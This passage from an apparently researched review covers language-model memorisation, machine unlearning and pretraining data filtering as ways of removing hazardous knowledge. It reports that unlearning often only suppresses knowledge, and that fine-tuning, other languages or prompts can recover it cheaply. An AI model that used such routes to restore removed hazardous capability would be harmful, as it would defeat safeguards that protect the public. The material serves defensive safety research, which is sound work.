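GPT-5.4 avoided "the asleep cat" about as consistently as people did, but it accepted "the asneld cat" more readily than "the blelming cat". When Bonial and colleagues asked the models directly which invented adjectives belonged with "asleep", the models identified them almost perfectly, yet they did not extend the restriction on putting "asleep" before a noun to a new adjective of the same class. The results for people and models are only roughly comparable, because people produced their own sentences while the models chose between two given sentences.

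The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues tested familiar verbs, and Bonial and colleagues also found that models avoid unusual uses of familiar words. The models even carried over some restrictions to invented verbs when the meaning offered a clue. GPT-4o-mini chose the pattern of "sold her sister the document" 35% of the time for an invented verb that meant something like "sell", but only 12.5% for one that meant something like "transport". The remaining dispute is whether models avoid unusual forms because of the competing ones.

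The best way to find out is to remove the competing forms from the training data. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, did this with 115-million-parameter models trained on 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. For each of six verbs, they trained one set of models without sentences such as "she made me laugh", and another without an equal number of other uses of the verb, such as "he laughed". If preemption were responsible, models trained without "made me laugh" should have been more likely to accept "Tommy laughed me".

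Removing "made him laugh" from the training data made "laughed him" less probable. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on one pattern raises the probability of the other because many verbs allow both, as in "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil". When the researchers removed the "made him laugh" pattern for all verbs, they found a weak effect in the direction that preemption predicts.

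Wang and colleagues also criticise the measure that Guo and colleagues used. More examples of "donated the books to the library" make that sentence more predictable, which widens the gap between the two forms even if the model assigns the same probability to "donated the library the books" as before. This considerably weakens the fine-tuning result. Wang and colleagues removed few sentences (99 for "laugh" and 15 for "smile") and used small models, but their study is the more direct test. It suggests that repeating one form does not teach a model to avoid a particular alternative with the same meaning.

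Language models can learn something from the absence of a form. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of continuations that occur lowers the probability of those that do not. This penalises an unused form whether or not another form expresses the same meaning, so it is closer to entrenchment than to preemption. It may be enough to prevent errors with familiar words, but it does little to prevent "the asneld cat", where the adjective is new.

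### When generalising requires memorising

In 2020, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner may have to memorise some individual cases to do well on new ones, although much of the evidence above makes memorisation look like a failure to generalise. Natural data contains many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of the total. If a kind appears only once in the training data, and nothing else in the data shows how to treat it, the learner must remember that example to get future cases of that kind right.

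In simplified form, the cost of not memorising is

added error = number of one-off examples ignored × average share of future cases that are of the same kind

Suppose a learner trains on a million cases, and 10% of all cases belong to 100,000 rare kinds, each accounting for one case in a million. About 36,800 of these kinds will appear exactly once in the training data, and together they will make up 3.7% of future cases. A learner that ignores examples it has seen only once could get all of those future cases wrong.

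The same 10% might instead consist of 100 million kinds, each accounting for one case in a billion. About 99,900 of them would appear exactly once in the training data, but together they would make up only 0.01% of future cases, so memorising them would be almost useless. A single example doesn't reveal whether its kind is moderately rare or extremely rare. If accuracy is the only goal and memory is plentiful, a learner should therefore memorise every such example.

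Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found signs of this in image recognition. In many cases, memorising an unusual training picture helped the model recognise a very similar picture in the test set. They measured memorisation by comparing models trained with and without a given picture, the method that Zhang and colleagues later applied to text.

English adjectives ending in -ive fit this argument because no simple rule gives the noun for all of them, so a model has to memorise many individually. GPT-J picked the more common noun for 84% of these adjectives, far more often than the ending alone would allow. Memorising individual words also made its response to the made-up adjective "pepulative" less like people's.

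The argument does not show that a model needs verbatim recall. To predict "manipulativeness", a model has to remember which ending goes with "manipulative", but not any sentence that contained the word. Feldman and others later built artificial tasks in which every accurate learner must store nearly everything about many examples, including irrelevant details. It is unclear how closely ordinary language resembles those tasks.

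The argument is also not a reason to include many copies of the same example. The benefit comes from learning a rare case at all, and a second copy adds no information about it. But language models seldom retain much from a single exposure, so a rare fact may need to occur several times before a model can use it. Deduplication keeps at least one copy of each rare case, but it may leave some of them too infrequent for the model to learn.

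## Is knowledge that was repeated often harder to unlearn?

Knowledge that was repeated often is usually harder to unlearn. In the most direct experiments, models kept more of a fact after unlearning if it had appeared more often in the training data. Current methods also tend to damage other knowledge that resembles the target. A model that no longer answers questions on a subject may still hold much of the knowledge in its parameters.

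### How unlearning works

The surest way to remove a text's influence is to train a new model without it. That costs too much for a large language model, so developers adjust the finished model instead. Most methods minimise a loss with two parts:

L = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model loses the target knowledge. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and α sets its weight.

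One family of methods raises the model's ordinary loss on the forget set. The simplest, gradient ascent, minimises a forget loss equal to the log-probability of the answer that the model should forget. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can go on changing the parameters until the model is useless. Cutting the probability from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the forget loss by 3.9, and cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by another 4.6, although the model had already almost stopped giving the answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) and a simpler variant, SimNPO, use a loss that levels off once the answer has become improbable. Refusal training instead teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

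Another family disturbs the model's internal states. The best-known example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, give its loss, which in simplified notation is

L = |h(forget) − c × u|² + α × |h(retain) − h₀(retain)|²

Here h is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same state before unlearning, u is a random direction and c is a fixed number. When the model reads about the target topic, the first term pushes its state towards a meaningless point, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The second term keeps the states for other text where they were.

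### How researchers measure success

If retraining without the forget set is the ideal, a good method should produce a model that behaves like the retrained one. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, could check this directly because they worked with image classifiers, which are cheap to retrain. They combined three comparisons into one score:

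score = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃)

The three values of d are the differences in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. If the models differ by 10 percentage points on the forget set and by 5 on each of the other two, the score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81.

By this standard, some requests need no unlearning. Zhao and colleagues found that classifiers retrained without the pictures that the original model had memorised least still recognised them, because similar pictures remained in the training data. Similarly, a model retrained without one of 1,000 paraphrases of the brass sentence would still know how much brass expands. That result would satisfy someone who wants a document withdrawn, but not a developer who wants the model to lack hazardous knowledge, whatever its source.

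Researchers can rarely retrain a large language model without the target data for comparison, so they usually report how far the model's scores fall on questions about the target and how well it still performs on everything else.

### Frequent and rare facts

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested the effect of frequency by training four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. One-sixth of the people formed a high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as those of a low-count group of the same size. The models also trained on questions about half of the people, all outside these two groups, and learned to answer about 80% of the questions about the other half correctly.

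Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about one detail, such as a person's employer. Afterwards they tested the models on that detail with questions and with the openings of biographies to complete. Under gradient ascent, the smallest model's score on the questions fell below 20% for both groups, so frequency seemed to make no difference. But when it completed biographies, it scored about 20 percentage points higher for the high-count people.

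SimNPO gave similar results, and the effect of frequency appeared at every model size. Larger models were better at losing the answers while keeping the biographies. Refusal training removed almost nothing, since the score for completing biographies stayed at or above 98% in both groups.

Krishnan and colleagues drew a new sentence template for each extra biography of a person, so people with more biographies also had more varied ones. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the number of exposures from the effect of varied wording.

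A test with real facts used OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. The questions covered capital cities, who wrote particular books, and assorted facts from Wikipedia. They were grouped by how often the subject of each question occurred within 200 tokens of its answer in the training data. Facts in the frequent group were typically at least 100 times as common as those in the rare group. For the same loss of general usefulness, the model forgot less of the frequent group. In some cases it stopped giving a frequent fact as an answer, yet still scored at least 99% when it only had to judge whether a stated answer was true.

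This agrees with the controlled experiment but is weaker evidence about frequency itself, because a famous capital also appears in more kinds of text than an obscure one and connects to more of the model's other knowledge.

The damage to other knowledge looked worse when the models had to generate answers. In the smallest GPT-2 model, unlearning cut the score on questions about unrelated people by about 25%, but the score for completing their biographies by only 10%. OLMo-7B became worse at answering questions, sometimes much worse, while its scores on short versions of two multiple-choice tests did not fall. A multiple-choice test requires only that the model give the right option a higher probability than the others, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss serious damage.

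### Forgetting one text and keeping its neighbours

Wei and colleagues used the Hubble models to test whether unlearning can remove some texts while leaving similar ones intact. From the training data of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, they chose passages from little-read books and biographies of invented people that each appeared 256 times. They tried to remove half of these texts from the model and keep the other half. They used a second model, trained without any of these texts, as the reference for complete forgetting.

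Three methods were tested at many settings: RMU, representation rerouting (which is related to RMU), and SatImp, which raises the loss on the forget set but weights some tokens more heavily than others. None came close to the goal, though SatImp came closest. All three made the model more like the one that had never seen the texts, even on the half it should have kept, and made it worse on texts of the same kind that neither model had seen.

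The retain set in this test was general text from Wikipedia. When Wei and colleagues instead used the texts they wanted the model to keep, the overall pattern did not change, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

Every target had 256 copies, so the experiment cannot show whether texts with fewer copies would have been easier to remove. It does show that the methods are imprecise. Removing some of the biographies weakened the model's memory of the others, even though they described unrelated people and shared little except a template.

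### Evidence in the other direction

One experiment gives some evidence that repetition instead makes unlearning slightly cleaner. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German. They added sets of 512 ordinary sentence pairs to the training data, with each set appearing 1, 10 or 100 times. They then applied gradient ascent to one set at a time, measuring after each step how much of the set remained memorised and how well the model translated.

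They report in an appendix that difficult examples with more repetitions had slightly better trade-offs between forgetting and translation quality. They attribute this to these examples being less prone to "over-unlearning", in which a model ends up assigning a text a lower probability than a model never trained on it would. The design may partly explain the result, because each set received the same 16 steps, and a sentence that appeared only once in training leaves so little to remove that 16 steps can easily go too far.

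The effect was small. Elsewhere in the same paper, Baluta and colleagues write that removing more memorised or more difficult examples does more damage to the model. *Scrub It Out!* (2025), a study of a code-writing model, also found that the number of duplicates strongly affected how useful the model remained after unlearning. Removing memorised code with few duplicates disrupted the model less.

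In image experiments by Zhao and colleagues, most unlearning methods did worse on the pictures that the classifier had memorised more. These results do not settle whether repeated knowledge is harder to unlearn, because the experiments measured counterfactual memorisation, which picks out unusual pictures rather than repeated ones. The difficulty also depends on the method, since methods that train the classifier to give false labels did better on highly memorised pictures.

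### Does a recited text leave a trace of its own?

Research on entrenchment suggests two opposing predictions. High token frequency protects irregular forms from change, so text repeated often in training should resist removal. But in Bybee's account, very frequent forms also lose their connections to related ones. If a memorised text becomes similarly disconnected in a language model, developers might be able to delete its trace without affecting other knowledge. Knowledge abstracted from many sources would have no separate trace to delete, because the parameters that hold it would also hold related knowledge. In that case, developers could remove a memorised weapons recipe but not the skill needed to carry it out.

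Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for a separate trace in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measured curvature, which is roughly how sharply the loss rises when the parameters shift in a given direction. A shift raises the average loss if many texts depend on that direction, but hardly changes it if only one memorised text does, so the direction looks flat. They removed the flattest directions from some feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B. The model then recited far less of its training data, including passages that the researchers had not singled out.

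The edit preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from facts in the prompt, but it made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory. Recitation therefore seems partly separable from reasoning, but much less so from factual knowledge. The flatter directions also respond to other text, and in one layer the flatter half responded only 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages.

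Reducing recitation in general is easier than deleting one chosen text. Huang and colleagues found that recitation draws on a model's general language ability. When they tested unlearning methods on recited passages, the methods often failed to remove the passages and made the model worse at language in general. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' results, because one wrong token can stop a recitation even if the model still stores most of the passage.

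Texts that have little in common with the rest of the training data should be the easiest to isolate. Baluta and colleagues tested this with random strings of ten letters and digits. Unlearning the strings hardly affected translation, whereas unlearning ordinary sentences quickly made it worse. This was partly because one pass of unlearning removed less of the random strings, which needed more steps. A recipe is written in ordinary language, so it is more like the sentences than the random strings.

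Even a famous text may have no well-defined set of copies to remove. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tried to stop models from reciting particular songs and books. Forget sets built by searching the training data for matching strings often suppressed recitation only weakly. A broader set, chosen with knowledge of how they would test the model, almost eliminated recitation but damaged the model's knowledge of other works. Quotations and near-duplicates may partly explain why string matching often worked only weakly, since Shilov and colleagues found that altered copies also add to verbatim recall.

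The other half of the argument is that abstracted knowledge cannot be removed cleanly. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested a version of this by fine-tuning some models on one wording of each fact about invented people and others on three. In 44 of 48 comparisons, the facts seen in three wordings were as easy to unlearn as those seen in one, or easier, whereas the argument implies they should have been harder. Many of the differences were small.

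How the facts were combined in the text mattered more. The table gives scores for two models after gradient ascent. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost the targeted facts and the others at the same rate, and a higher score means that it lost the targeted facts faster:

| How the training text presented the facts | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact alone, in one wording | 0.63 | 0.62 |
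| Each fact alone, in three wordings | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Woven into an account of a person, with only some facts to forget | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| The same, but with every fact in its own sentence | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Woven into an account of a person, with all the facts to forget | 0.55 | 0.53 |

When the training text mixed a targeted fact with facts to keep, unlearning was not selective at all. It worked better when each fact had its own sentence, or when the goal was to remove everything about a person. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that every unlearning method they tested on image classifiers did worse when the classifier represented the forget set and the retain set in similar ways. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026), a theoretical paper, also concludes that unlearning is harder when the retrained model would depend more on the retained data.

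So the argument from entrenchment uses the wrong criterion to separate items that are easy to unlearn from those that are hard. A fact that a model can use in many wordings may be fairly easy to remove if it stands alone, and a recited passage may be hard to remove if it resembles text that the model should keep. Some items seem more isolated than others. Cheng (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* that easily unlearned samples depend on shorter pathways in the early and middle layers, while difficult ones depend on longer pathways that reach the late layers.

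The argument may still hold for skills. Wu and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach isolated facts in at most three wordings, whereas in pretraining a model abstracts from thousands of documents. *PULSE* (2025), a study of a model that handles both images and text, found that unlearning knowledge from pretraining damaged the model's general ability more than unlearning knowledge from fine-tuning. It suggests this may be because in pretraining the model also learns how a person is related to other people and things. Hazardous skills probably have many such links to ordinary science.

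### Tests on hazardous knowledge

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers usually pair it with MMLU, whose roughly 14,000 questions cover 57 subjects, to check whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge.

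In October 2026, Jin and colleagues published results for nine unlearning methods on three recent open models, which they used for comparison with a method of their own. The table shows five of the nine on Qwen3.5's knowledge of biology. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems for which the model has to write out a solution:

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
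| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 81.0% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 77.4% | 83.6% |
| SimNPO | 76.4% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

Gradient ascent alone destroyed the model. With a retain loss, it removed almost nothing. RMU did best, and one can work out how much of the model's advantage over guessing it removed:

share removed = (83.2 − 44.1) / (83.2 − 25) = 67%

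In cybersecurity, RMU lowered the same model's score from 57.6% to 27.5%, close to guessing, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. No method was best on every model and subject.

Here too, the damage did not show up in multiple-choice scores. After Jin and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain loss to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, Qwen3.5 still scored 78.6% on MMLU but solved none of the GSM8K problems.

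Unlearning also affected neighbouring subjects. On another model, Gemma 4, RMU reduced the WMDP biology score from 78.9% to 29.2% and the overall MMLU score from 74.3% to 70.0%. Afterwards, the model scored only 60.4% on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects. Removing knowledge of dangerous biology thus tends to remove some knowledge of ordinary biology too, much as unlearning some of the Hubble biographies weakened knowledge of the others.

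These results do not show whether frequency makes hazardous knowledge harder to remove, because WMDP does not separate facts that appear often in the training data from facts that appear rarely. They do suggest that such knowledge has many sources. WMDP comes with a collection of texts to use as a forget set, and *SHRED* (2026) reports a search of those texts for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. Much of what WMDP tests must therefore come from other documents, and a model retrained without the forget set might still answer those questions correctly.

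### Suppression and removal

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer expresses it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three outcomes. The first is behavioural suppression, in which the model stops giving the information in response to ordinary prompts but may keep it in its parameters. In the second, the model's internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but still present. In the third, the model has truly forgotten the knowledge, which the survey calls an open challenge for large language models.

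A model can score low on a test of knowledge that its parameters still hold. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal states while it runs, without changing its parameters. The method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. By both measures, this looks like nearly perfect unlearning.

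Asking a question in a different way can reveal knowledge that remains after unlearning. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) found that knowledge erased in one language often remained accessible in others. However, changing layers that serve all languages extended the erasure to as many as 12 languages after training on three.

Knowledge that was repeated often in training may be especially likely to survive unlearning, as the often-repeated biographies did in experiments by Krishnan and colleagues. Further training has often restored knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned, which is a particular concern when developers publish a model's parameters.

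## Can hazardous knowledge be kept out or set apart during training?

Unlearning often leaves hazardous knowledge in a model, so developers also try to stop the model from acquiring it. They can delete hazardous documents before training, or train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in parameters they can later remove. In experiments, both approaches have withstood later fine-tuning better than unlearning has. But neither reliably stops a model from using hazardous text in its prompt, and nobody yet knows how much a large model could work out from harmless sources.

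### Deduplication and filtering

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 hazardous documents. They might all be copies of one recipe, or they might be 10,000 different papers, manuals and forum answers about the same methods. Deduplication keeps one copy of each text, whatever its subject. A filter judges documents by their subject, and this one catches 95% of the hazardous ones:

| Treatment | Left of 10,000 copies | Left of 10,000 different texts |
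|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | 1 | 10,000 |
| Filter | 500 on average | 500 |
| Deduplication, then filter | 0, or 1 if the filter misses it | 500 |

For copies, 500 is only an average. A filter normally classifies identical texts the same way, so it would remove all 10,000 copies or none. Removing duplicates first makes a mistake by the filter much less serious.

A single copy of a hazardous recipe left in the training data should do little harm, since people and language models can usually recite very little of a text after one exposure. If 500 copies remained, a model with several billion parameters could probably recite much of the recipe, though it might be poor at adapting the steps.

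If 500 different texts remained after deduplication, the model would probably reproduce none of them verbatim. But if they covered the same facts, each fact would appear in hundreds of wordings, and the model could probably use it in new contexts, much as people extend a pattern they have met in many different examples. If each text covered different facts, most facts would appear only once and the model would retain little. Deduplication therefore protects mainly against verbatim recall and removes very little widely documented knowledge.

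The developers of the Beam model used deduplication and filtering for different purposes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they removed duplicates and near-duplicates to reduce memorisation, and used filters against personal data and sexual content. They left detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

### Reciting a text after its copies are gone

Deleting every exact copy of a text does not always prevent a model from reciting it. In the main experiment of *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They collected the 50-token document openings that each model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. The model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete 151,598 of them. The researchers then deleted every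 exact occurrence of these openings from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers instead deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, the models still completed about 1%. The sequences they completed after exact deletion included famous quotations, while those they completed after the strictest deletion were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers searched the corpus for a few randomly chosen sequences that the models still completed, and found near-duplicates of every one.

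They also showed that a model can assemble a text from damaged versions. They fine-tuned models on as many as 2,000 garbled versions of a passage of about 1,000 characters. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce one passage word for word even when half the tokens had been replaced at random. Each version preserved different words, and together they contained the whole text.

To prevent a model from reciting a dangerous recipe, a developer would therefore have to find its altered copies as well. Matching on five tokens would catch most of them, but it would also delete many harmless passages that share a common phrase. A filter based on subject rather than wording avoids this problem.

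### Filtering experiments

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, aiming for models that lacked the knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions.

Their filter began with a list of technical terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 specialist documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus. The strong version of the filter removed the rest, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

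The unfiltered model was trained on a deduplicated corpus and still scored 50% on the WMDP biology questions. This overstates its knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore prepared two harder tests, one of which left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on this test the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss in other subjects, reading comprehension or common sense.

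Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, against 33.7% for the unfiltered one. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. But even the unfiltered model scored close to chance, so we can learn less about filtering from this test than from the *Deep Ignorance* experiment.

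Chen and colleagues also found that testing classifiers on artificial documents can be misleading. Of the six kinds they compared this way, the best was a large model following written instructions. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. Real web pages evidently differed from the artificial documents.

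Both experiments removed whole documents, but hazardous information can also sit in a few words of an otherwise harmless one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of an article on growing vegetables in water that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A model can learn from many such snippets. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted it.

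Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting medical documents with hiding only the medical tokens, and expressed the results in compute:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical examinations. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

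Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in models trained on protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins was wider for larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed.

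Some developers already filter the training data of biological models in this way. Maiwald and colleagues cite Evo 2, which was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, which was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Less is public about general language models. Several developers have said that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, none had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' descriptions of their models still often omit how much data they filtered.

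Filtering seems less useful against bad behaviour than against knowledge. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that insulting someone requires no precise facts, whereas the details of a laboratory method come from a small set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

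### Fine-tuning and prompts

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it further, so its safeguards have to survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of specialist biology text for about 10,000 steps. The models resisted over ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes hazardous text.

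The advantage was smaller in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Restoring their largest model's medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token filtering.

Even the stronger results are modest when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100. Restoring their own largest filtered protein model to the level of the unfiltered one took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor and cost $47 to $79.

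These prices apply only if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting it may be the harder part, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That difficulty protects secrets better than published science. An attacker could find the missing viral protein sequences, for example, in public databases.

Developers may be able to make relearning harder. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which moves the parameters in the opposite direction from ordinary training on text about the target subject. In a model of 113 million parameters, suppression alone made medical knowledge harder to restore, and combining it with filtering did so with less loss of general performance. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models on false biology, but found no convincing benefit and sometimes saw higher scores on the hazardous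 questions.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the summary of a particular scientific paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included that summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, but no combination held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the summary with the questions.

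The danger depends on what the attacker can obtain. A model that repeats a recipe from its prompt gives little help to someone who already has the recipe, but it may help them understand a difficult paper. Developers who run a model on their own servers could also make use of its ability to draw on information in the prompt, by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

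### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering out a document discards everything a model could have learned from it. Developers can instead train on the document but direct what the model learns into parameters they can delete afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method for doing this by controlling which parts of a network each piece of training data can change. Later work has applied the idea to repeated texts and to whole subjects.

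In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried updating one group of neurons only on repeated stories and another group only on all other stories. The model became worse at predicting new stories because the second group had learned nothing from the repeated ones. Deleting the first group made the predictions even worse because the rest of the network had come to depend on it.

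Their solution was to train most neurons on every document. In one model, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were shared, and the other 30% formed a pool. Each document had a number that determined which pool neurons were switched on, so every copy of a story used the same ones. Those neurons were often off for other stories, so a story's exact wording could build up there. In the shared neurons, training on other stories kept erasing that wording but strengthened what the stories had in common. After training, the researchers deleted the pool.

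They tested this on models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary training made repeated stories far more predictable than new ones, and deleting the pool closed at least half of this gap. The models with memorisation sinks predicted new stories about as well as ordinarily trained models, and at least as well as models trained on deduplicated data. So memorisation sinks can keep some of the benefit of repeating good text, which deduplication gives up.

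The method needs labels showing which documents are copies of each other. It still worked when 10% of these labels were wrong, but much less well when 50% were. It also offers little protection against 10,000 different texts about the same hazard, because each text would have its own selection of neurons and the shared neurons would learn the facts the texts have in common. Ghosal and colleagues suggest labelling documents by topic instead, but did not test this.

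Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did confine a topic, with a method called selective gradient masking. It sets aside a small part of the network and treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the target topic changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
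- Text with no clear label trains the whole network as usual.

At the end of training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The researchers used this to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same level of general performance, the masked model knew less biology than either filtered model. But it needed about 5% more compute to reach that level than a model trained normally. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model:

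| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The main advantage of masking is that it still works when some target documents are not labelled. Another experiment used Spanish as the target in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. When the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the finished model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters too.

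At the same rate, the 500 hazardous documents that a 95% filter misses would teach a model about as much as three or four documents normally do. This estimate is optimistic because Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology. The models were also too small to test weapons knowledge meaningfully. Shilov and colleagues expect the models to still be able to use hazardous text in a prompt.

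In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once by giving an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run provided versions that would otherwise have required five filtered models. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the method gave results close to those of filtering. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well, although the main test used only about half a million tokens.

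These methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues developed a way to relocate knowledge in mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. These models divide their feed-forward layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. The researchers added new experts, trained only those on hazardous text, and trained the original experts on general text. They then removed the new experts and applied RMU lightly to the rest of the model.

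On WMDP's biology questions, the resulting version of Qwen3.5 scored 32.4%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 42.8%, whereas a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the procedure puts the removable experts back into the model for fine-tuning and removes them again afterwards. The result is therefore useful to a developer who wants to continue training, but it does not show how well the public version would resist fine-tuning by an outsider.

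The methods suit different kinds of memory. Where nobody has tested a combination, the table gives the effect one would expect from how the method works:

| Method | Recitation of a repeated text | Usable knowledge from many texts |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Large reduction, except for near-copies it misses | Little effect |
| Filtering by subject | Large reduction if the filter recognises the text | Large reduction in the best experiments |
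| Memorisation sinks | Partial reduction | Little effect expected |
| Parameters reserved for a topic | Reduction expected if the text belongs to the topic | About as large a reduction as filtering |

### Can a model infer what developers removed?

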